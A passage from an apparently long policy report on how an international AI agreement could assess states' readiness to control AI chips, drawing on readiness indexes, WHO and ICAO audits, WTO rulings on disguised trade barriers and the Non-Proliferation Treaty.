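The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) notes that UNESCO designed its Readiness Assessment Methodology to accompany its recommendation on AI ethics. A national team answers questions about the country's law, society, economy, science and technology, then produces a report with recommendations instead of a rank. A government can answer frankly because nothing depends on the result, but for the same reason other states could not rely on the assessment.

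The Peddling Peril Index is the only one of these instruments that focuses mainly on export enforcement. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear proliferation, has published it since 2017. It scores about 200 countries and territories on international commitments, legislation, ability to detect illicit trade, ability to stop its financing, and enforcement. It gives financing and enforcement more weight than legislation. The index still relies on public records, and it covers strategic goods in general, so before Malaysia extended its permits to AI chips in 2025, a good record on centrifuge parts would have been weak evidence that it controlled servers.

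| Instrument | Chip registers | Export enforcement | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | No | No | No |
| Oxford Insights (Iida and colleagues) | Computing capacity only | No pillar | Monitoring of new risks |
| AGILE (Zeng and colleagues) | AI infrastructure only | No pillar | Governance instruments, no test of skill |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | No | No | Whether an institute exists |
| World Internet Conference (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh) | AI systems, not chips | No | Yes, from published results |
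| UNESCO | Computing capacity only | No | Ethics and oversight |
| Peddling Peril Index | No | Yes, from public records | No |

A state could score well on every row and still be unable to say how many AI chips it has.

### What an average hides

Suppose states are scored on four duties: giving inspectors access, keeping the register, stopping illegal shipments and checking cloud customers. One state scores 90, 90, 90 and 10, and another scores 65 on each. The first ranks higher, with an average of 70, although it fails one duty almost completely. If that duty is access, the state's three high scores mean little, because inspectors cannot go in and confirm them.

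Egypt's overall readiness score covers a wide spread of pillar scores. It scored 57.5 overall in the Oxford Insights index for 2025 and 100 on the policy capacity pillar, level with the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. It scored 62.81 on resilience. Oxford Insights weighted all pillars equally in the 2024 edition, according to *Data Critique*, a page from a University of California, Los Angeles project. If it did the same in 2025, Egypt averaged about 45 on the other four pillars.

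Using the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four scores, reduces the problem but does not remove it. It penalises a very low score, so the uneven state gets 52 and the even one 65, which reverses their order. But if the uneven state raised its weakest score from 10 to 25, it would get 65.3 and rank above the even state again while still failing the duty.

The alternative is to set a minimum standard for each duty, with no total score. A state that fails on access cannot make up for it with a good register. This approach suits duties whose failure harms other members. It is less suited to the ability to read foreign test reports, because a state that lacks it mainly harms itself.

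Setting a separate minimum for each duty gives a competent state more chances to fail by accident. A state that passes each test 95 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance of passing four tests but only a 60 percent chance of passing ten. One retest of each failed duty would raise those figures to 99 and 97.5 percent. An agreement should therefore test few duties and allow a second attempt. The retest should use new sites and new chips, because a second attempt also helps weak states pass.

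### Assessors who visit

Health and aviation agencies send people to check whether countries are ready. The World Health Organization (WHO) began its Joint External Evaluation in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had shown that governments' reports on themselves were unreliable. A country first scores itself on about fifty indicators, such as laboratory testing and disease surveillance, from 1 for no capacity to 5 for sustainable capacity. A team of foreign experts then spends about a week with its officials, asks for evidence, visits places such as laboratories and emergency centres, and agrees final scores with the hosts. The WHO publishes the results with a list of priorities but gives no overall score. The evaluation is voluntary, and the hosts can bargain over the scores because they have to agree to them.

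The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has run mandatory audits of national aviation regulators since 1999. Auditors work through several hundred questions, read files such as pilots' licensing records, and visit airlines and airports. The main score is the percentage of applicable questions that a state answers satisfactorily. A state could score 90 percent on 700 questions and have all 70 of its failures in the inspection of airlines.

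ICAO has a separate category for this, the significant safety concern, which covers cases where a regulator creates an immediate risk by letting somebody fly without meeting minimum standards. If the state does not fix the problem quickly, ICAO warns every other member, whatever the state's percentage. Thailand received such a warning in 2015. Japan, South Korea and China restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its international carriers. ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. A state with 90 percent of its AI paperwork in order but also a hidden cluster would need similar treatment.

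### Whether the scores predicted performance

Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) tested the health scores against the Covid-19 pandemic by comparing countries' results in the Joint External Evaluation with their Covid deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlation was weak, at 0.37, so the scores accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in deaths. The share of people over 65 predicted deaths, but the evaluation scores did not. The scores were also a poor guide to how soon a country detected its first case, which depended mostly on its travel links with China.

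A larger study in *The Lancet* in 2022 covered 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness indexes and rates of infection or death among the infected. Trust in government, trust between people and low corruption were associated with fewer infections. A 2023 analysis of a different instrument, the Global Health Security Index, found lower excess mortality in countries with higher scores, after adjusting for age and for deaths that countries had not reported as Covid. Some of the researchers had worked on that index, but the adjustments are sensible.

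Deaths are a harsh measure, because they also depend on age, luck and political decisions that no laboratory score could capture. The American case is more informative. The 2016 evaluation of the United States rated its laboratories highly, but in February 2020 the first test kits from its public health agency were faulty, and testing fell weeks behind. The assessors were right about the laboratories' capacity, but it failed on a new task under time pressure, which they had not tested.

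The evidence from aviation is more encouraging but thin. ICAO's safety reports have shown more accidents per flight in regions that had implemented fewer of its standards, most clearly in Africa. Those regions also had older aircraft and poorer airports, so poverty may explain both the low audit scores and the accidents. Individual countries provide little data. At the world rate of about two accidents per million departures, a country with 50,000 departures a year would expect one accident in ten years.

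Audits can also miss fraud. In June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that about 260 of the country's 860 pilots held suspect licences, many because other people had allegedly sat their exams. A national inquiry had uncovered the suspect licences, and ICAO raised a significant safety concern only afterwards. A chip register could likewise pass an audit despite containing false entries.

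An AI agreement should rely less on asking whether a procedure exists and more on making officials use it. Health agencies already do this in exercises. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention Polaris II, in which the WHO tested in April 2026 how several countries shared information and mobilised staff in a simulated emergency. Some public health experts also want to judge countries by whether they can detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one and complete the first response within seven more. The equivalent for chips would be the number of days from a disappearance to its discovery, then to a report to the verification body, and then to a visit to the last known site. In a country where 1,000 chips could vanish at once, all of these steps would have to fit within 12 days, the time those chips would need for a run prohibited under the MIRI draft.

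### A specification for an accession assessment

An assessment for an AI agreement informs two decisions: whether to admit the state, and whether to trust its declarations enough to issue a clean report and approve large chip shipments. Admission requires only a few legal powers to be in place. The table assigns each test to the states that have the relevant duty, and its numbers are suggestions.

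| Duty | Who takes the test | What the assessors do | Minimum | If the state falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sites to inspectors | Every state with chips | Read the law, then name three sites without warning | Law in force; each site open within 24 hours | No law: accession waits. Late opening: inspectors stay in the country |
| Hold and trace shipments | Every state; more traces for transit hubs | Give customs the serial number of a server that crossed the border and ask where it went | Law in force; correct answer within ten days | No law: accession waits. Failed trace: the body holds back new shipments |
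| Keep the register | States above the exemption ceiling | Look for 300 listed chips on site, and look up 300 chips found on site in the register | No unexplained gap | No clean report; new chips go only to sites with resident inspectors |
| Support a declaration of few or no chips | Exempt states | Repeat part of the search with customs, distributors and universities | No covered cluster that the state missed | The state searches again with outside help |
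| Have frontier models tested | States that host a frontier developer | Read the law, then watch a qualified institute test a model | Foreign testers get in before release | No law: accession waits. Weak testing: another institute does the work |

For the state with 4,750 chips, checking a sample of 300 register entries has a 95 percent chance of revealing a problem if 48 of the chips (1 percent) are missing. The second sample, which checks chips on the floor against the register, catches chips that the owner never declared. Neither sample covers sites the state does not know about, so assessors should also bring sales records from chipmakers and ask officials to account for a few purchases. The United States would currently fail the last test because it has no law that admits foreign testers.

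Opening three sites on time is weak evidence that a state will do so reliably. A state that opens only 80 percent of sites on time would still have about a 50 percent chance of opening all three on time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a state is at least 90 percent reliable, inspectors would need 29 on-time openings in a row. The verification body should treat the first result as provisional and add every later inspection to the record, which requires no extra visits.

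Some tests should involve deception. In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, set up a front company, bought sensitive military and dual-use parts, and mailed dummy versions abroad without being stopped. Assessors could similarly send dummy servers through a transit port to see whether customs catches them. One senior official would have to know in advance, or a customs officer who caught the shipment would start a real criminal case.

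Assessors need protection from pressure. In 2021 the World Bank dropped its *Doing Business* ranking of countries' business rules after a law firm reported that senior leaders had pressed staff over China's score. A mixed team, like those suggested for aid, would help if it had no member from the state's main chip supplier or its rivals. The state should see the findings first and be able to attach a reply. Publishing a pass or "not yet" for each duty is safer than publishing numbers, because other governments could use an average as a pretext to keep a state out. The WHO gave no totals, but researchers calculated averages anyway.

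Assessments would cost the verification body only about $1.3 million a year. This assumes that assessors visit 40 hosts, transit hubs and chipmaking countries once every four years, or ten a year, and that each visit costs as much as the first assessment in the aid package. Exempt states would need only a short visit and a check of their records.

A country's role can change within months, so four years is too long to wait. A state that has been exempt should take the register test, with a small delivery as the trial, before the first large shipment leaves the factory.

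## When entry requirements become barriers for poorer states

Honest assessors can still keep out the wrong states if the drafters chose the wrong requirement. A disguised barrier is a requirement that drafters present as technical but whose main effect is to exclude. Suppose an AI agreement required every member's chips to answer a location check once an hour. A data centre in Frankfurt would pass easily, but many sites in West and Central Africa would fail because much of the region has daily blackouts. Yet an hourly check would give the verification body little more information than a daily one.

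An entry rule that excludes states with frequent blackouts may be an oversight. Drafters who overlooked the problem could change the rule once someone pointed it out, but drafters who wanted to keep a rival out would soon find another requirement with the same effect. Outsiders can rarely prove intent, because a government with a protectionist motive usually has a respectable one as well. They can measure the rule's effect by listing the states it would exclude and counting how many would add real risk if admitted. Exclusion alone does not make a rule unfair. Requiring a law that admits inspectors also excludes some states, but a poor state can pass that law, and nothing else can replace it.

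### Trade law's tests for technical rules

Trade negotiators have dealt with this problem for decades, because a pollution or safety rule can protect domestic producers as well as a tariff can. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets its members depart from its rules for purposes such as protecting health or conserving natural resources, but not if they treat countries in the same situation differently without good reason, or use the exception as a "disguised restriction" on trade. According to the legal scholar Lorand Bartels, these limits have decided a number of disputes.

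The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers binding product rules and the procedures for checking that products meet them. It forbids unnecessary obstacles to trade, whether intentional or not. Rules may restrict trade no more than a legitimate objective requires, taking account of the risks of not meeting it. Checks may be no stricter than the importing country needs to be adequately confident that products comply. Members must also, on request, help others build the institutions and laws they need to join international checking systems, but both sides must agree on the terms, which weakens the duty. A committee can grant developing countries temporary exceptions.

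The first major ruling on the exceptions concerned petrol. A 1993 US regulation required petrol sold in most of the country to be no dirtier than in 1990. American refineries had to match their own 1990 petrol, and could reconstruct missing records from later data. Importers could use 1990 records only if these were complete, which regulators did not expect. Otherwise their petrol had to match the American average. If a refinery in Texas and one in Venezuela had both made petrol 20 percent dirtier than that average, the Texan refinery could go on selling it, but an importer of the Venezuelan petrol would have to offset the difference with cleaner fuel.

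Venezuela and Brazil complained, although SUNS (1996), a bulletin on trade and development, pointed out that neither disputed the United States' right to set standards for petrol. The United States argued that its officials would struggle to verify records abroad and that importers would claim their petrol came from whichever refinery suited them. In the WTO's *United States* (1996), the appeal judges agreed that these difficulties were real to some degree and that the regulation served a legitimate purpose. They still ruled against the United States because it had not adequately explored cooperation with the Venezuelan and Brazilian governments, and had counted the cost of a uniform standard for its own refiners but ignored the cost for foreign ones.

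The judges called the result a disguised restriction on trade without requiring proof of a hidden motive, because the United States must have foreseen the discrimination and could have avoided it. Its regulators had proposed letting some foreign refineries use their own records, but Congress refused to fund the change. The judges held the United States responsible for the actions of both, so a founding member of an AI agreement could not expect to excuse an unfair rule by blaming its legislature.

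The second ruling concerned shrimp. The United States required its own trawlers to fit a device that lets sea turtles escape from the net, and in 1989 it tried to extend the requirement to foreign trawlers (Howse and Neven, *US–Shrimp*). To export shrimp to the United States, a country needed a certificate, which it could get by adopting a programme comparable to the American one or by showing that its fishing posed no threat to turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban on uncertified shrimp. According to Musto and Redgwell (2017), this was the first claim by a coalition of developing countries against a developed WTO member.

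In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges found the design of the US restrictions on shrimp imports reasonable, partly because they exempted farmed shrimp and countries whose fishing did not endanger turtles. But the judges rejected the American argument that a good purpose alone could justify treating countries differently. The United States had given countries in its own hemisphere, mainly in the Caribbean, money, technical help and three years to adapt, while other countries had four months. According to the WTO's handbook, the United States lost because of this unequal treatment. It had also turned away shrimp caught with the required turtle-protection device if the boat's country had no certificate, and it gave rejected countries neither written reasons nor an appeal.

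The United States then made its guidelines more flexible and tried in earnest to negotiate a turtle agreement with the Asian countries. When Malaysia challenged the ban again in 2001, the judges upheld it because the United States was now applying its demanding requirement fairly.

These rules would do little to protect a state shut out of an AI agreement, because they govern trade, not treaty membership. Trade law also has a security exception, which Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists alongside the general ones, and states that export AI chips would surely invoke it. In December 2019, the WTO's appeal body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases, after the United States blocked new appointments. An AI agreement would therefore need its own tests.

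### Five questions for an AI agreement

The trade rules and rulings suggest five questions to ask about any entry requirement.

1. **Does the duty fit the state's holdings?** A count of chips is a substitute for what members really worry about, which is dangerous AI. The Institute for Law & AI has published a paper on laws that rely on such substitutes, which often catch harmless cases or miss dangerous ones. A 1967 treaty, for example, banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union developed a missile that came down before it had completed one. A chip registry is too broad if a university with 40 chips needs a full-time office, and too narrow if it ignores a company that rents thousands abroad.
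2. **Do the founding members meet it themselves?** The judges in the petrol case wrote that limiting only imports in the name of conservation would be "naked discrimination". The same would be true of founders that inspected others but not themselves.
3. **Is there a cheaper way to the same assurance?** WTO members have to consider accepting each other's different rules as equivalent, and where appropriate they specify the result a product must achieve instead of its design. An AI agreement could likewise require an owner to prove within 48 hours where a chip is, and leave the method open.
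4. **Is help available?** The shrimp case adds that it must be available to rivals as well as friends.
5. **Who decides, and can the state appeal?** WTO members that check imported products must tell applicants precisely what is wrong with an application and have a procedure for complaints. Under the MIRI draft, an appeal to the Executive Council would go back to the two governments that had taken the decision.

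An appeal panel drawn from states without a frontier developer would be more convincing. It would have to work faster than the WTO did in the petrol case, which took almost 16 months from complaint to final ruling. In an emergency, WTO members may introduce a rule without advance notice if they explain why and hear comments afterwards. The verification body could similarly hold a suspicious shipment at once and give the state a hearing within weeks. For smaller complaints, members could question each other in a standing committee, as the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* page describes. Members that want a requirement should bear the burden of proof, as a state claiming an exception does in trade law.

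The American chip rule of November 2026 would do badly on the second and fifth questions. It exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements, so a Malaysian company that filed the same reports about an identical building could reasonably ask why it needed a licence. Washington might answer, correctly, that it can punish an American company more easily, but it gave much the same answer about foreign refineries.

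### An institute, a registry and approved chips

The table applies the questions to three requirements that founding members might propose.

| Question | National evaluation institute | Compute registry | Purchase of approved chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the state's holdings? | Only where a frontier developer is based | Yes, above a ceiling for small holders | Poorly; a hospital's server would count like a giant cluster |
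| Founders comply? | The US has an institute, but an underfunded one | The US has no count of its own chips | The US bill covers only chips abroad |
| Cheaper way? | Pooled tests and a small office to read the results | Half a post for states with few chips | Resident inspectors; chips sent in by courier |
| Help available? | Some, through joint tests | Almost none | None for buyers |
| Who would decide? | Whoever judges the institute's competence | The verification body, by counting chips | Probably the exporter's government |

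Requiring every member to run an institute for original testing would create a disguised barrier, even if unintentionally. On the earlier estimates, such an institute costs $13.3 million a year at lower salaries, about five times as much as the whole four-year aid package for a poor data-centre host. Most of the states excluded would have no frontier developer and so nothing to test. The requirement would be reasonable if it applied only to states that host a frontier developer.

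The registry is easier to justify because other members cannot get the same information without it. It becomes a barrier when a state has too few chips to spread the cost over. The $500,000-a-year office from the aid example would cost a state with 40 chips $12,500 per chip each year, or 40 percent of the price of an H100. The founders should also complete their own registries first. Kenya could reasonably refuse a US request to list its chips if the US government could not list the chips in Virginia.

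Mandatory purchase of approved chips is the hardest of the three to defend. Replacing the 4,750 H100s in the aid example would cost about $147 million. Two resident inspectors at each of five sites, at $1,200 a day each, would cost $4.4 million a year, or $22 million over five years, and could also notice if someone linked two clusters. A state might prefer new chips if it were about to buy some anyway, because the built-in functions would then be cheap.

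If a state must buy approved chips to join, and only one country's companies make them, every new member has to buy from those companies and accept the foreign control that comes with the chips. If the rule instead specified what the verification body must learn, a state could meet it with Chinese chips, American chips or inspectors.

### The exclusion argument

Governments and writers who fear exclusion see AI rules as the latest way for a few countries to keep their lead. On 16 November 2026, the day after ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. In July, President Xi had warned the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that unequal access to technology could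 create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper. "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he said, and offered to help developing nations build their capabilities.

The World Internet Conference's 2025 report argues that measures taken "under the guise of 'technology control'" have not stopped AI from spreading, and that the rivalry behind them leaves countries less able and less willing to take part in governing it. China benefits from this argument because it is the main target of American chip controls and wants to sell its own AI abroad, but poor countries still have reason to worry about being shut out.

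Gomes, writing from Brazil, expects that when governments restrict access to AI models without offering a supervised alternative, people will use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies, and turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Activity would then move to places where nobody can audit it. He supports checks built into hardware and an international body similar to the IAEA, and he thinks supervised computing with subsidised access would keep more users within reach of auditors. If he is right, excluding a weak state from an AI agreement could make its chips harder to monitor.

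Writers in Africa have often worried more about dependence than about too much regulation. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that imported Western systems do not suit African problems, hold back local products and leave the continent relying on foreign software and infrastructure. She also objects that these systems arrive with little regulation or scrutiny. Her argument counts against requiring states to buy approved foreign chips, but it could support a national authority that knows who owns the computers in its country and what they are used for.

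India's older complaint is about who writes the rules. After the WTO's shrimp rulings, the foreword to *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence* (Srivastava and Ahuja, 2002) called for limits on the WTO's dispute body and for countries to build consensus through negotiation. India had won most of its case, but judges were settling a question that it thought governments should negotiate. On AI, India favours flexible rules that countries can adapt to local needs over strict, uniform ones, according to The Daily Jagran. India would resist a uniform entry test even if it could pass it.

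### The case for a high bar

Defenders of strict entry requirements can answer that one hidden cluster might defeat the whole agreement. Dirty petrol from one refinery adds a little pollution, which an importing country can tolerate for a year during a legal dispute. But a developer who wants to train a prohibited model needs only one country where officials do not look. He will go to the one member that would not catch him, even if the other 99 almost certainly would, so good enforcement on average is not enough. Another paper from the Institute for Law & AI lists this kind of rule-shopping, along with uneven governance capacity, among the reasons to regulate AI internationally. The trade test also allows a rule to be as strict as the risk of failure requires.

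False assurance would harm poor states too. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending forged payment orders. A country with few security engineers is more exposed than a rich one to a model that automates such attacks, and it has no intelligence service to warn it that a clean report was wrong. A poor state could also host a hidden cluster without knowing it, and under the MIRI draft other members could, as a last resort, destroy that cluster by force.

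A dishonest poor member would also harm the honest ones. Chip exporters that had lost shipments through one small state might stop selling to any small state, much as several countries restricted new flights by every Thai airline after ICAO warned about Thailand's aviation regulator. Some complaints about exclusion are self-serving, since a government that earns money from smugglers or anonymous tenants has a strong motive to call inspections colonial.

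The disagreement depends largely on what happens to the chips when an agreement turns a state away. If exporters can keep chips out, refusal protects everyone else but harms the excluded state. If the chips are already there, refusal only keeps inspectors away from them. Gomes's evidence for displacement comes mainly from the smuggling that followed American controls on China, where buyers had a great deal of money, and from employees who used banned chatbots. That evidence is of little use for predicting what would happen in a country that could not afford smuggled servers. The argument for admission is therefore strongest for data-centre hosts and transit hubs, which are also the states where lax enforcement would do the most damage. Admitting them but withholding a clean report, as suggested earlier, would meet most of the concerns on both sides.

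### Unequal duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT offers more than half a century of evidence on how states react to unequal duties. It lets the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep nuclear weapons and bans every other member from having them. Only those other members have to accept IAEA inspections, although the five have volunteered some of their civilian sites. In return, members agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though all five still have nuclear weapons.

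The Brazilian diplomat João Augusto de Araújo Castro argued in the early 1970s that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty froze the distribution of world power. In 1979 the Kenyan scholar Ali Mazrui argued in the BBC's Reith Lectures that African states should acquire nuclear weapons, partly to shock the great powers into disarming. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended his country's 1998 nuclear tests in the article *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

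Resentment of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms kept few states out. Apart from North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, the only UN members outside the treaty are India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. Of these, India has objected most on principle, though it also had a nuclear-armed China on its border. But the states that resisted longest were often the ones with the most advanced nuclear programmes. Argentina joined only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Both had already accepted full inspections under a 1991 agreement, with much of the work done by an agency they ran together. Brazil evidently minded sharing control with a neighbour less than joining a treaty that ranked it below the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

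There is little sign that resentment led members to cheat. The IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Mexico, Indonesia and South Africa, which have long criticised the five nuclear-weapon states for failing to disarm, are not among them. Iran complains about double standards, but it had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years before inspectors uncovered it. Security fears and the ambitions of rulers explain the six cases better than the treaty's inequality does. Six cases are too few to settle the question, though, and states that resent a treaty may have other reasons to obey it.

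Resentment has more clearly made members less willing to accept new duties. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further treaty restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Brazil still has not accepted the Additional Protocol. Egypt has also refused it, citing Israel's absence from the treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear powers has joined.

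That pattern would be a serious problem for an AI agreement, which would probably have to tighten its limits every few years as algorithms improved. The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because its training limit also binds the United States and China. It would still preserve their lead if their companies could keep using models trained before the limit took effect, much as the NPT's 1967 cutoff let five states keep their arsenals. The Council could tighten the limit without other members' votes, but it would need their police and inspectors to enforce it.

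In 2008 nuclear exporters agreed to trade with India, although it had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested weapons. Treaty members that had given up weapons partly to gain such trade could complain that a non-member got it anyway. An AI agreement would invite the same complaint if exporters sold chips freely to a powerful state that refused inspection while a poor member waited for its chip register to be approved.
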